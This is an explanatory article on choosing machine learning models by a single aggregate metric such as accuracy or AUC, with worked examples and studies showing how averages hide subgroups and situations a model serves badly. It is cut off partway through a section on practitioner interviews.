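# Choosing Machine Learning Models by a Single Score, and the Groups and Situations It Hides

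## What does it mean to develop a model against a single metric?

A machine learning model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of rules that a programmer wrote. To build a spam filter, engineers collect emails that people have marked as spam or legitimate. They then run a learning algorithm, which adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the marks as closely as possible. Engineers usually build several candidate models, varying the data, the size of the model, the length of training and much else, and may end up with dozens. Choosing which candidates to keep, develop further or release is called model selection. Teams often do this by computing one number for each candidate and keeping the one that scores highest. A number that summarises a model's results over a whole test set is called an aggregate metric. The most familiar is accuracy,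 the share of cases that the model gets right.

The method only works if the team keeps some data out of training. A model can do very well on the examples it was trained on and badly on new ones, so its score on the training examples is weak evidence of how well it works. In his handbook *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), the computer scientist Andrew Ng separates three sets of data. The learning algorithm runs on the training set. The team uses the development set, or "dev set" (also called the validation set), to compare candidates and make design choices. It uses the test set only to estimate how well the system performs, not to make decisions.

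The third set is needed because the dev set becomes less reliable as a team uses it to choose between models. The model that scores best on the dev set may partly owe its score to a chance fit with those particular examples, so after many rounds of selection the score overstates how well the system works. Engineers call this overfitting to the dev set. *Datasets*, a page in Google's introductory course, warns that both held-out sets "wear out" with repeated use and recommends collecting fresh data. It also describes how duplicate examples can spoil a test. A spam filter scores 99% on both training and test data, and the engineers then discover that the two sets contain copies of the same emails.

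Once the data is ready, developers repeatedly think of an idea, write the code, run an experiment that produces a score, and use the score to decide what to try next. In Ng's experience, even expert researchers try many dozens of ideas before they find something satisfactory, and the first few usually fail. How fast a team improves its system therefore depends a good deal on how fast it can complete each cycle.

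### The basic measures

Suppose a team tests a spam filter on 1,000 emails, 100 of which are spam. The spam emails are the "positive" cases, meaning the ones the model should detect.

| | Model flags as spam | Model lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 80 (true positives) | 20 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Legitimate | 45 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

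Accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of cases, here (80 + 855) / 1,000, or 93.5%. Recall, also called sensitivity or the true positive rate, is the share of positive cases that the model detects, here 80 / 100, or 80%. The false negative rate is the share it misses, 20%. The false positive rate is the share of negative cases that the model flags, here 45 / 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of the model's flags that are correct, here 80 / 125, or 64%.

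The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 71% here. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with 100% precision and 2% recall would have an ordinary average of 51% but an F1 score of about 4%, which better reflects that it misses nearly everything it should catch.

All of these figures depend on a threshold. Most such models give each email a score, and the team decides how high the score must be before the filter blocks the email. A lower threshold catches more spam but also blocks more legitimate mail. To judge a model across all thresholds, engineers plot recall against the false positive rate at each one. The result is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUC. Google's *Classification* page describes the AUC as the probability that the model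 scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

One set of predictions can look good or poor depending on the measure. The filter in the table is right 93.5% of the time, yet more than a third of its spam flags are wrong. A filter that never flagged anything would still reach 90% accuracy on the same emails. If spam made up 1% of the mail, as in an example from Google's course, that filter would reach 99%. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) traces a related weakness in AUC to the false positive rate. When negatives vastly outnumber positives, a low rate can still mean many false alarms. If the same 100 spam emails were among 99,900 legitimate ones, a 5% false positive rate would produce 4,995 wrong flags and 80 right ones.

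No measure is best for every task, and the choice depends on which mistakes are worse. Google suggests using recall when missed cases are worse than false alarms, and the false positive rate when false alarms are worse. Other tasks have their own measures. Speech recognition, for instance, has the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken.

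### The case for one number

Ng advises teams to compare models by a single number instead of several measures. He gives the example of two classifiers that detect pictures of cats. Classifier A has 95% precision and 90% recall, and classifier B has 98% precision and 85% recall. Neither is plainly better on these figures, so the team could argue over which to choose. Their F1 scores, 92.4% and 91.0%, put A ahead. A single number helps a little with two candidates and much more with fifty, because the team can rank them all at once and everyone has the same idea of what counts as an improvement.

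Ng also argues that a metric lets a team detect small gains. Without a dev set and a metric, the team would have to put each new classifier into its app and play with it for hours, and still wouldn't notice an improvement from 95.0% to 95.1% accuracy. Yet much of a system's progress, Ng writes, comes from accumulating dozens of gains of that size. The dev set has to be large enough to show them. With 100 examples, each answer is worth a full percentage point, so a gain of 0.1 points cannot show. With 10,000 examples, Ng thinks a team has a good chance of detecting it.

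That last estimate is somewhat generous. A gain of 0.1 points on 10,000 examples is a net gain of ten right answers. If the old and new models disagree on only 20 examples and the new one is right on 15 of them, luck is an unlikely explanation. If they disagree on 200 and the new one is right on 105, the gain could easily be due to chance. Ng says that most teams do not bother with significance tests during development and that he rarely finds them useful for measuring interim progress. Skipping them is defensible for a team that wants to move quickly and can tolerate some wrong decisions, but some of the gains it records will be noise.

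Early in a project, the choice of which number to optimise may not matter much. In *Rules of Machine Learning*, a collection of engineering advice from Google, Zinkevich defines a metric as any number a team cares about and an objective as the metric the algorithm tries to optimise. He tells teams to measure many things but not to agonise over the objective at first, because all the metrics tend to rise together in the early stages. A team that optimises for clicks will probably see time spent on the site go up too.

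Machine learning research follows much the same recipe, which Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, sums up as one simple trick: split the data, allow anything on the training set, rank the models on the test set and let their builders compete. Critics object that researchers overfit to the benchmark or build models that exploit quirks of its data. Some evidence suggests that the rankings hold up better than the scores. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) looks at ImageNet, a well-known public test of image classification. A model's exact score there is a poor guide to its score on other image collections, but models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to do better elsewhere. This is encouraging for model selection, since a team choosing among candidates needs the order more than the exact scores.

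### Averaging over markets

Ng's last example of a single number has the largest consequences for the people a system serves. A team tracks the accuracy of its cat classifier separately in four key markets: the United States, China, India and "Other". Ng suggests combining the four accuracies into one number by taking their average or a weighted average. He calls this one of the most common ways to combine metrics.

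The four markets are subgroups, which are groups of the people or cases a model serves that share an attribute. The attribute can be a country, sex, accent, the hospital that took a scan or the type of lesion in it. A scenario is a kind of situation a deployed system can meet, such as a road closure or a blurred image. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting a model's results separately for each subgroup or scenario. Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, use the term for results broken down by groups of people. They compare the practice to the US Food and Drug Administration's rule that clinical trials report results by race, gender and age. They note that face recognition researchers have broken down results by the same attributes, and by conditions such as pose and lighting, since the early 2000s.

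The team in Ng's example already has a disaggregated evaluation, with a separate accuracy for each market, but it averages the four figures before making a decision. A gain in one market can then offset an equal loss in another, and the average shows neither change. Ng's simple average does have an advantage over plain accuracy across all pictures, which would weight each market by the number of pictures it contributed. The simple average gives India the same weight as the United States, however few Indian pictures the team has. Ng also insists elsewhere in the book that the dev set should cover all four regions, because the goal is to do well in all of them.

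### Optimising and satisficing

Some goals do not average sensibly, and for these Ng has a different method. He describes three classifiers:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80 ms |
| B | 92% | 95 ms |
| C | 95% | 1,500 ms |

One could invent a formula, such as accuracy minus half the running time, but Ng finds this unnatural. Such a formula is indeed arbitrary, because the winner depends on the choice of units, which has nothing to do with what users want. With accuracy in percentage points, A scores highest if time is in milliseconds, and C scores highest if time is in seconds.

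His alternative is to set a limit on running time, say 100 milliseconds, and choose the most accurate classifier that stays within it, which is B. Running time is then a satisficing metric, which only has to reach a set level, and accuracy is the optimising metric, which the team makes as high as it can. A team with N criteria can set thresholds for N − 1 of them and optimise the last. For a phone app, the team might limit both running time and file size and maximise accuracy.

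The method also suits problems where reducing one kind of error tends to increase another. A smart speaker that listens for a wake word such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri" can miss the word when someone says it (a false negative) or wake when nobody has said it. Ng proposes minimising the false negative rate, on condition that the device wakes by mistake no more than once in 24 hours of operation, a limit that is easy to understand and test.

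The thresholds in this scheme can apply to more than speed or file size. A team could require at least 90% accuracy in each of the four markets, then choose the model with the highest average accuracy among those that qualify. Ng does not do this in his market example, although his next chapter describes the method.

### When the number is wrong

Ng asks his teams to choose a first dev set and metric in less than a week, because he thinks an imperfect target is better than a long debate. He also asks them to change either one quickly if it proves unsuitable. The warning sign is that the metric ranks classifier A above classifier B while the team believes B is better for the product. Mature systems such as spam filters are an exception to the one-week limit, and he has seen teams spend months on better test data for them.

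Ng gives three likely reasons why a metric might favor the wrong model. The team may have overfitted to the dev set, in which case it needs a new one. The dev set may no longer resemble what users send. For example, a dev set of mostly adult cats will mislead a team whose users mostly upload kittens. Or the metric may measure the wrong thing. In Ng's example, classifier A is more accurate but occasionally lets a pornographic picture through, which is unacceptable in a cat app. He recommends switching to another single metric that heavily penalizes such pictures, rather than continuing to choose classifiers by hand without a metric the team trusts.

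Ng also insists that the dev and test sets reflect the data a team expects in future and wants to do well on, which may differ from the data it has. He gives the example of a cat detector built from website pictures. It does well on a test set drawn from the same websites but poorly in the app, where users upload blurry, badly lit phone photographs. Engineers call this a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Ng suggests that before launch, a team can at least ask friends to send in pictures from their phones.

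### What courses teach now

Online courses still teach this advice. Ng's *Structuring Machine Learning Projects* has more than 520,000 enrolled learners on Coursera, and its syllabus includes separate lessons on the single-number metric, on satisficing and optimising metrics, and on when to change metrics. Another course, Full Stack Deep Learning's *Metrics* (2019), teaches that "machine learning systems work best when optimizing a single number" and offers averages, thresholds or a purpose-built formula as ways to produce one.

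Google gives similar advice in *Measuring success*, part of a course on managing machine learning projects. The page, last updated in July 2025, tells teams to "agree on a single metric to evaluate models against", since different metrics can favour different models. It also asks for "acceptability goals", which work much like Ng's satisficing metrics. For a model that detects fraudulent payments, a team might maximise recall while keeping precision above a set level. One of the sample goals is recall above 97% for the top five categories, so these goals can apply to parts of the data as well as to the whole.

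The same page distinguishes the quality of a model from the success of the product. It gives the example of a model that predicts with 95% quality which customers are about to leave. The company loses more customers after introducing it, perhaps because the predictions come too late to act on. Google writes that teams typically release a model to 1% of users first and watch what happens to the business. Zinkevich similarly describes an engineer whose new feature raises the rate at which people install apps, but the team declines to launch it because the number of daily users has fallen by 5%. A team may therefore use a single metric for its daily experiments and several to decide whether to release.

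Google's *Fairness* module also warns that strong results for the majority may hide poor ones for a minority, and that overall accuracy, precision and recall will not necessarily reveal the problem. Ng gives a similar warning in a letter to readers, *High Test-Set Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Ng, 2021), which opens with a conversation he says he has heard too often. A product manager complains that a system does not work for her application, and the engineer can only repeat that it did well on the test set. Ng writes that if a model for predicting loan repayment is accurate on average but disproportionately wrong about applicants from one minority group, a lender would be "foolhardy to blindly deploy it".

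## How can a high average hide a group that is served badly?

Overall accuracy can hide a failure like the one in Ng's loan example because each group counts only in proportion to its size. If every case in a test set belongs to exactly one of k groups, then

overall accuracy = s₁a₁ + s₂a₂ + … + sₖaₖ

where s is a group's share of the cases and a is the model's accuracy on that group. Recall follows the same formula if s is the group's share of the positive cases, and the false positive rate does if s is its share of the negative ones.

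Suppose a team sells a photo classifier in four markets and has to choose between two candidates.

| Market | Share of cases | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 96% | 94% |
| Second | 20% | 95% | 94% |
| Third | 15% | 94% | 93% |
| Fourth | 5% | 70% | 90% |
| Overall accuracy | | 94.2% | 93.65% |
| Average with equal weights | | 88.75% | 92.75% |

Model A's overall accuracy is 0.60 × 96 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.15 × 94 + 0.05 × 70 = 94.2%. On 10,000 cases, A makes 580 mistakes and B makes 635, so a team that chooses by overall accuracy keeps A. A makes 155 fewer mistakes than B in the three larger markets combined, but 100 more in the fourth, which has only 500 cases. Users in that market get a wrong answer 30% of the time with A and 10% of the time with B.

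Choosing A is defensible. If every mistake is equally bad, whoever it affects, 55 fewer mistakes is a real gain. But a team that sees only 94.2% and 93.65% does not know that choosing A means accepting worse results in the fourth market for better results across the other three. The ranking also depends on the make-up of the test set. If the fourth market supplied more than about 7.5% of the cases, with the other three in the same proportions, B would have the higher average without any change to either model.

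With equal weights, B wins by 92.75% to 88.75%. But equal weights can still hide a weak group. A model that scored 97% in three markets and 80% in the fourth would also average 92.75%. The right weights depend on the team's goals.

The formula also sets an upper limit on a group's error rate. A group's mistakes are part of the total, so its error rate cannot exceed the overall error rate divided by the group's share of the cases. Model A is wrong 5.8% of the time, so its error rate in the first market can be at most 5.8% / 60%, or 9.7%. For the fourth market, the same calculation gives more than 100%, so the overall error rate sets no limit there. A model with 99% accuracy could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of the cases.

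### Simpson's paradox

In Simpson's paradox, a difference that appears in every group vanishes or reverses in the combined totals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) illustrates it with figures that the statistician Edward Simpson published in 1951. Half the patients recover whether they receive a treatment (20 of 40) or not (6 of 12). Yet treated patients recover more often among both men (8 of 13 against 4 of 7) and women (12 of 27 against 2 of 5). Women recover less often than men in this example, and they make up most of the treated patients but a minority of the untreated ones, which lowers the treated patients' overall recovery rate.

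The same thing can happen to a team that compares two models on different data. In this invented example, the team tested its old model last year and its new one this year, after users had started uploading many more blurred photos.

| | Clear photos | Blurred photos | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 855 of 900 (95%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 915 of 1,000 (91.5%) |
| New model | 485 of 500 (97%) | 350 of 500 (70%) | 835 of 1,000 (83.5%) |

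The new model is better than the old one on both kinds of photo but eight points worse overall, so anyone who read only the last column would go back to the old model.

A reversal can happen only if the two scores being compared come from different mixes of groups. When a team runs both models on the same test set, the shares in the formula are identical, so a model that is more accurate in every group must also be more accurate overall. This is a good argument for the shared development set. The same reasoning applies to recall and the false positive rate, but not to precision, which is calculated only from the cases a model flags, and each model flags different ones. Suppose one model flags 90 cases in the first group, 90% of them correctly, and 10 in the second, 50% correctly. Another flags 50 cases in each group, 92% correctly in the first and 54% in the second. The second model has higher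 precision in both groups, but its overall precision is 73%, compared with 86% for the first model.

### Why AUC can mislead too

AUC does not split up so neatly, because it compares pairs of cases, one positive and one negative, which may come from different groups. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, break it down as a sum over every combination of groups i and j:

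AUC = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ × nⱼ × AUCᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of positive cases that belong to group i, nⱼ is the share of negative cases that belong to group j, and AUCᵢⱼ is the probability that a positive from i outranks a negative from j. Only the terms where i and j are the same group measure how well the model ranks cases inside a group.

Sudjianto and Liu (2025) give a small example in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*. In the first group, a model scores two positives at 0.9 and 0.8 and a negative at 0.4. In the second, it scores a positive at 0.6 and two negatives at 0.7 and 0.3. The model ranks the positive above the negative in eight of the nine possible pairs, for an AUC of 0.889. The one error is within the second group, where the model gets only one of two pairs right, no better than chance. Sudjianto and Liu suggest also reporting a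 measure whose overall value, unlike AUC, is the average of the group values weighted by each group's share of the data. One such measure is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

Overall AUC can even be higher than the AUC in every group. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUC was 0.931 on test images from both hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's.

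This happened because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai, where it appeared in 34.2% of X-rays, than at the NIH, where it appeared in 1.2%. In the full collection, about 73% of the positive-negative pairs combine a Mount Sinai positive with an NIH negative, and a model can order those correctly just by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues got an AUC of 0.861 by ranking the images by hospital alone. They also trained a network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. For a doctor at Mount Sinai deciding which of the hospital's own patients to see first, the relevant AUC is the 0.805 that the model scored on that hospital's X-rays.

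In a synthetic example from *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), the predictor has an AUC of 0.67 over a whole region but about 0.5 in each of its two parts, which is no better than chance. The same difficulty can arise when researchers try to predict which of a language model's attempts at a problem will succeed. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) shows that with one attempt per problem, a pooled AUC measures only how well the predictor separates easy problems from hard ones.

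Computing AUC separately for each group would have exposed the weakness in the pneumonia model, but it can miss errors in ranking people from different groups against each other. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on data about 6,167 people from COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The model was meant to rank people who did not reoffend within two years above people who reoffended violently. Judged by AUC within each group, it seemed to serve Black people slightly better, with 0.737 against 0.701 for White people. But it ranked a Black person who had not reoffended above a White person who had reoffended violently in only 60.4% of pairs. With the races swapped, the figure was 81.3%.

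AUC also doesn't depend on the threshold at which a model raises an alarm. If a model added 0.1 to the score of every patient in one group, that group's AUC would stay the same, but more of its healthy patients would cross the threshold used for everyone. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals and found no statistically significant race difference in AUC at either. False positive rates differed significantly by race in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. The median gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates was 12 false alarms per 100 images without the finding at the first hospital, and 6 at the second. Some racial groups were small, and the tests could easily have missed AUC gaps of several points, so the models may not have ranked patients equally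 well in every group.

### Groups that nobody has labelled

These calculations all require a record of each case's group, and often there is none. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "hidden stratification" for this situation. A single label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and have different consequences for the patient. If the test set has only the broad label, a model can fail on one kind without anyone noticing.

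Their most striking example is pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall makes the lung collapse. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. The team tested an existing neural network trained on ChestX-ray14, the NIH's public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled which test images showed drains, and the team recomputed the results.

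The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Precision was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. Of the pneumothoraces in the test set, 80% had a drain, so doctors had already found and treated them. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the patients who most needed a diagnosis were among the 20% without a drain, for whom the network was least accurate.

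The obvious explanation is that the network had learned a spurious correlation by detecting the tube. The gap alone does not prove this, since a pneumothorax without a drain may also be smaller and harder to see. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) also found a gap in new models trained on X-rays from a different collection, CheXpert, with drains labelled by two data science students. With 24,000 images for development, AUC was 0.85 on cases with drains, 0.77 on cases without and 0.81 on a mixture. Increasing the number of images from 4,000 to 24,000 raised all the scores but narrowed the gap only from 10 points to 8.

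Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a smaller effect in a much better model, which detects hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It caught 98.1% of the 643 fractures in the data, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures, which run through the neck of the thigh bone, and 90.0% of the 38 fractures that a radiologist had classed as subtle. About seven of the roughly twelve fractures it missed were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only 13% of the total. The numbers are small, but both differences from the overall rate were statistically significant.

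A group that a model serves badly can be a common one. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a model had an AUC of 0.91 overall and 0.98 on images with metal hardware, but 0.76 on images with degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. Part of the problem was the labels, which marked only 60% of the images with the disease as abnormal. The researchers who tested the model suspect that radiologists often leave unimportant findings out of their reports, and they doubt that this weakness would harm patients.

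They name four causes, which can act together:

- The subset is rare, like cervical hip fractures.
- Its labels are often wrong, as with degenerative joint disease.
- The signs that distinguish it are subtle.
- Most of the class has some feature that the subset lacks, such as a chest drain.

A group's rarity affects training as well as testing. *Addressing Hidden Stratification* (Sohoni, Dunnmon et al., 2020) describes a model that separates cats from dogs but has seen few examples of a cat breed that looks rather like a dog. Training usually minimises the average error, so the model learns a boundary that suits the common breeds and puts the rare one on the wrong side. The average test score then gives these errors as little weight as training did.

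Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found their subsets by labelling them in advance, reviewing errors and using automatic clustering. Each of these methods takes more work than computing one score.

### An audit of medical models

An average can also hide a model's failure on a whole diagnosis. Kale and Bajwa (2026), in *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models*, tested five open models that answer questions about images in words. They used images from ChestX-ray14, balanced so that differences in the mix of cases could not distort the results. Two sexes, three age bands, seven findings and two answers (present or absent) gave 84 combinations, with 72 images for each. That made 6,048 questions, with 432 positive and 432 negative cases for every finding. Each question asked whether one finding was present, and the model had to begin its reply with "Yes"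 or "No".

Random guessing would score 50%. The detailed comparison excludes MedVLM-R1, which answered yes to only 83 of the 6,048 questions. The table shows the overall accuracy of the other four models and their recall for each finding.

| | MedGemma-4B | Lingshu-7B | HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 69.8% | 62.0% | 53.4% | 51.8% |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 94.7% | 63.2% | 48.4% | 1.9% |
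| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 73.8% | 51.2% | 12.3% | 29.2% |
| Effusion (fluid around the lung) | 78.7% | 70.1% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Infiltration (abnormal shadowing) | 60.4% | 58.6% | 64.1% | 40.0% |
| Mass | 46.1% | 61.6% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Nodule | 43.3% | 53.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |
| Pneumothorax | 37.7% | 67.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL found none of the 432 pneumothoraces. Their written answers gave no sign of difficulty, and HuatuoGPT-Vision often wrote that the lungs were well expanded. For these two models, though, the average accuracy on yes-or-no questions, 52% or 53%, was low enough to deter anyone from choosing them.

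A team choosing between the two better models by accuracy would take MedGemma, which leads Lingshu by almost eight points. But MedGemma found only 38% of the pneumothoraces, while Lingshu found 67%. Although Lingshu raised more false alarms for pneumothorax, on about 14% of the images without it compared with 5% for MedGemma, it was still more accurate on that finding (76.7% against 66.3%). MedGemma found 95% of the atelectasis cases, but it also wrongly reported the condition in 68% of the images without it.

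Kale and Bajwa then tested possible explanations for the zeros. They worded the question in four different ways, including one that required a one-word answer, and Qwen2.5-VL never detected a pneumothorax. The one-word format raised HuatuoGPT-Vision's recall to 79% for nodules but only 6% for pneumothorax, and the gain on nodules came with about as many extra false alarms. Doubling the width and height of the images made no difference to Qwen2.5-VL on a sample of 100. Both models still scored zero on the 210 images where pneumothorax was the only finding. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found 19 of the 432 pneumothorax cases. MedGemma improved more with size, from 38% to 57% with a 27-billion-parameter model.

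The labels in ChestX-ray14 come from written reports and contain errors, and many of its pneumothorax images show drains, so a second test used SIIM-ACR, in which radiologists have outlined each pneumothorax. HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL again found none of 432 pneumothoraces, even among the 144 largest, while Lingshu found 86% and MedGemma 47%. In the full SIIM-ACR collection, 22.2% of the images show a pneumothorax, so a model that always answered no would be 77.8% accurate. The balanced design of the test made the failure much easier to see than it would be on ordinary data.

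The internal activations of the two failing models contained some information about the condition. Kale and Bajwa trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, and on the SIIM-ACR images it separated positive from negative cases with an AUC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.75 for HuatuoGPT-Vision. They conclude that the models partly represent a pneumothorax but suppress it in the answer. That is plausible, but a classifier can extract information that the model itself doesn't use, and the cause of the suppression is unknown.

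The audit found no significant differences by sex or age, so a team that broke down its results only by those two attributes would have missed the problem.

These are open models, most of them small, and they do not represent the frontier. Newer commercial systems recognise lesions much better, but they often report lesions that have been erased from the image. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) tested nine of these systems, including Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The models were right on 83% to 89% of images that showed a lesion. When the researchers digitally erased the lesion and asked again, the models still reported it in 41% to 62% of the images. Some erasures may have left traces, so specialists checked a sample of 36 and accepted 20. On those 20, the models reported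 the missing lesion 43% of the time.

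## Why does a known weakness often stay unfixed?

A team that finds a weakness in its model still has to decide whether fixing it is worth the time. Ng recommends a method called error analysis. In his example, a cat detector with 90% accuracy sometimes mistakes dogs for cats, and a colleague wants to spend a month adding outside software that handles dogs better. Ng suggests first taking 100 pictures from the development set that the model got wrong and counting the dogs. If only five of the 100 show dogs, even a perfect fix would remove just 5% of the errors and raise accuracy from 90% to 90.5%. If 50 show dogs, a perfect fix could raise accuracy to 95%. At a minute per picture, the count takes less than two hours.

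The team can compare several ideas in one pass by noting every problem it sees in each picture. In another of Ng's examples, 8% of the errors involve dogs, 43% involve lions, panthers and other big cats, and 61% involve blurry pictures. The shares add up to more than 100% because one picture can have several problems. Ng would work on the big cats or the blur before the dogs.

This is a sensible way to raise accuracy, but a category's share of the errors is a poor guide to how well the model handles that category. If a model is 90% accurate, 5% of its errors amount to 0.5% of all pictures. The model could be misclassifying one in twenty pictures from a group that makes up a tenth of the total, or every picture from a group that makes up 0.5%. In both cases, fixing all of these errors would raise accuracy by half a percentage point. The 5% is also a rough estimate, since five dogs in a sample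 of 100 would be unsurprising if the true share were anywhere from about 2% to 11%.

The same arithmetic applies to model A from the four-market example, which has an overall accuracy of 94.2%.

| Market | Share of cases | Accuracy | Mistakes in 10,000 cases | Share of all mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 96% | 240 | 41% |
| Second | 20% | 95% | 100 | 17% |
| Third | 15% | 94% | 90 | 16% |
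| Fourth | 5% | 70% | 150 | 26% |

Suppose the team can do only one of two projects. Raising accuracy in the fourth market from 70% to 90% would add 0.05 × 20 = 1.0 point to overall accuracy. Raising it in the first market from 96% to 98% would add 0.60 × 2 = 1.2 points. A team that ranks projects by overall accuracy would choose the first market, because a one-point gain there adds twelve times as much as a one-point gain in the fourth. If all four markets had equal weight, the fourth-market project would add 5 points and the first-market project 0.5.

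Ng warns that error analysis is not a rigid formula, and that a team also has to consider how much progress it expects and how much work each fix needs. This can favour the weak group. Halving the errors in a market where the model already gets 96% right may be very hard, while the fourth market may only need more training pictures. But improving a smaller group raises the overall score less. If the fourth market supplied 1% of the cases, the same 20-point improvement there would add only 0.2 points overall, which the team could match with a gain of a third of a point in the first market.

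Ng has seen teams in advertising, web search and product recommendation work hard for an improvement of 0.01%, because it directly affects profits. For a group that makes up 0.1% of cases, the model would have to improve by ten percentage points to raise the average that much. A company that judges such work by its effect on revenue will probably do it only if those users bring in enough money.

Public rankings add to the pressure. A researcher who needs to top a leaderboard to get a paper noticed has little reason to submit model B, with its lower average, however much better it serves the fourth market. (Leaderboards for language models have further problems of their own.)

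### When badly served users leave

A group that gets poor results can also shrink, which makes it count for even less. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, built a mathematical model of this process. A company trains a system, users try it, some of them leave, newcomers arrive, and the company retrains on data from whoever is there. For each group,

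users in the next round = users now × share who stay + newcomers

The share of a group's users who stay falls as the group's loss (a measure of how wrong the system is for them) rises. In the simplest version of the model, the share who leave equals the error rate. If the error rate stayed constant, the group would settle at the size where departures match arrivals, which is the number of newcomers divided by the error rate. With 1,000 newcomers per round, a group with a 10% error rate would settle at 10,000 users and a group with a 50% error rate at 2,000.

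Error rates change over time because training to minimise the average error favours the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups that each gained 1,000 newcomers per round. A single dividing line could classify both groups well, but the best line for one group alone was right only half the time on the other. The groups started out equal in size, and accuracy was high and similar for both. Then one group became slightly smaller by chance, the next model fitted the larger group a little better, and more of the smaller group left. After 500 rounds, the data contained almost nobody from the smaller group.

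The spiral requires that improving results for one group worsens them for the other, so a model flexible enough to suit both would not start it. Users must also react strongly enough to poor results. Suppose a system has to give everyone the same number, the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from the right answer. With equal groups, the best compromise is 0, and both have a loss of 1. If the first group grows to 55% of users, the best compromise moves to 0.1, and the losses become 0.81 for the larger group and 1.21 for the smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues assume here that the share of users who stay is e^(−loss), so about 44% of the larger group stay but only 30% of the smaller. They prove that the even split is unstable in this case, so any small imbalance grows.

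The departures can even make the product look better. If the fourth market shrank from 5% of model A's cases to 2%, and the team updated its test set to match, overall accuracy would rise from 94.2% to about 95.0% without any change to the model.

Hashimoto and colleagues also tested part of the process on people. They trained simple autocomplete systems on 366,361 tweets in what they call African-American English and Standard American English, varying the mix. Then they paid 1,000 online workers to type ten tweets each in one of the two dialects, using one of the systems. The workers rated their satisfaction and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers in their equations to simulate many rounds. In the simulation, retention in the minority group was about 70% with ordinary training and about 85% with a method designed to limit the model's loss on the worst-served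 group.

This is weak evidence that the spiral happens in real products. The workers typed other people's tweets in a dialect the researchers had assigned, and it is easier to say one would stop using a system than to stop. The later rounds were entirely simulated. People also put up with poor results when they have no alternative, such as when an employer or a hospital chooses the software. The study does establish that equal treatment at launch need not last if a company keeps retraining on its remaining users.

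A later analysis, *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), found that some common fairness rules can cause even more of a group's users to leave. A rule that equalises one quantity, such as the rate of favourable decisions, does not help if people leave because of a different one. When users leave in response to their loss (the model's error on them), keeping the loss equal between groups also equalises departure rates, and each group's share of users then settles at its share of newcomers.

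### What practitioners say gets in the way

Interview studies give some idea of what happens inside companies. For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2018), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at ten major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. For *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2021), Madaio, Egede and colleagues worked with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies. After interviewing managers, they led seven of the teams through two 90-minute workshops to plan a disaggregated evaluation of each team's product. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos interviewed 26 practitioners about projects in 23 countries for *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025).

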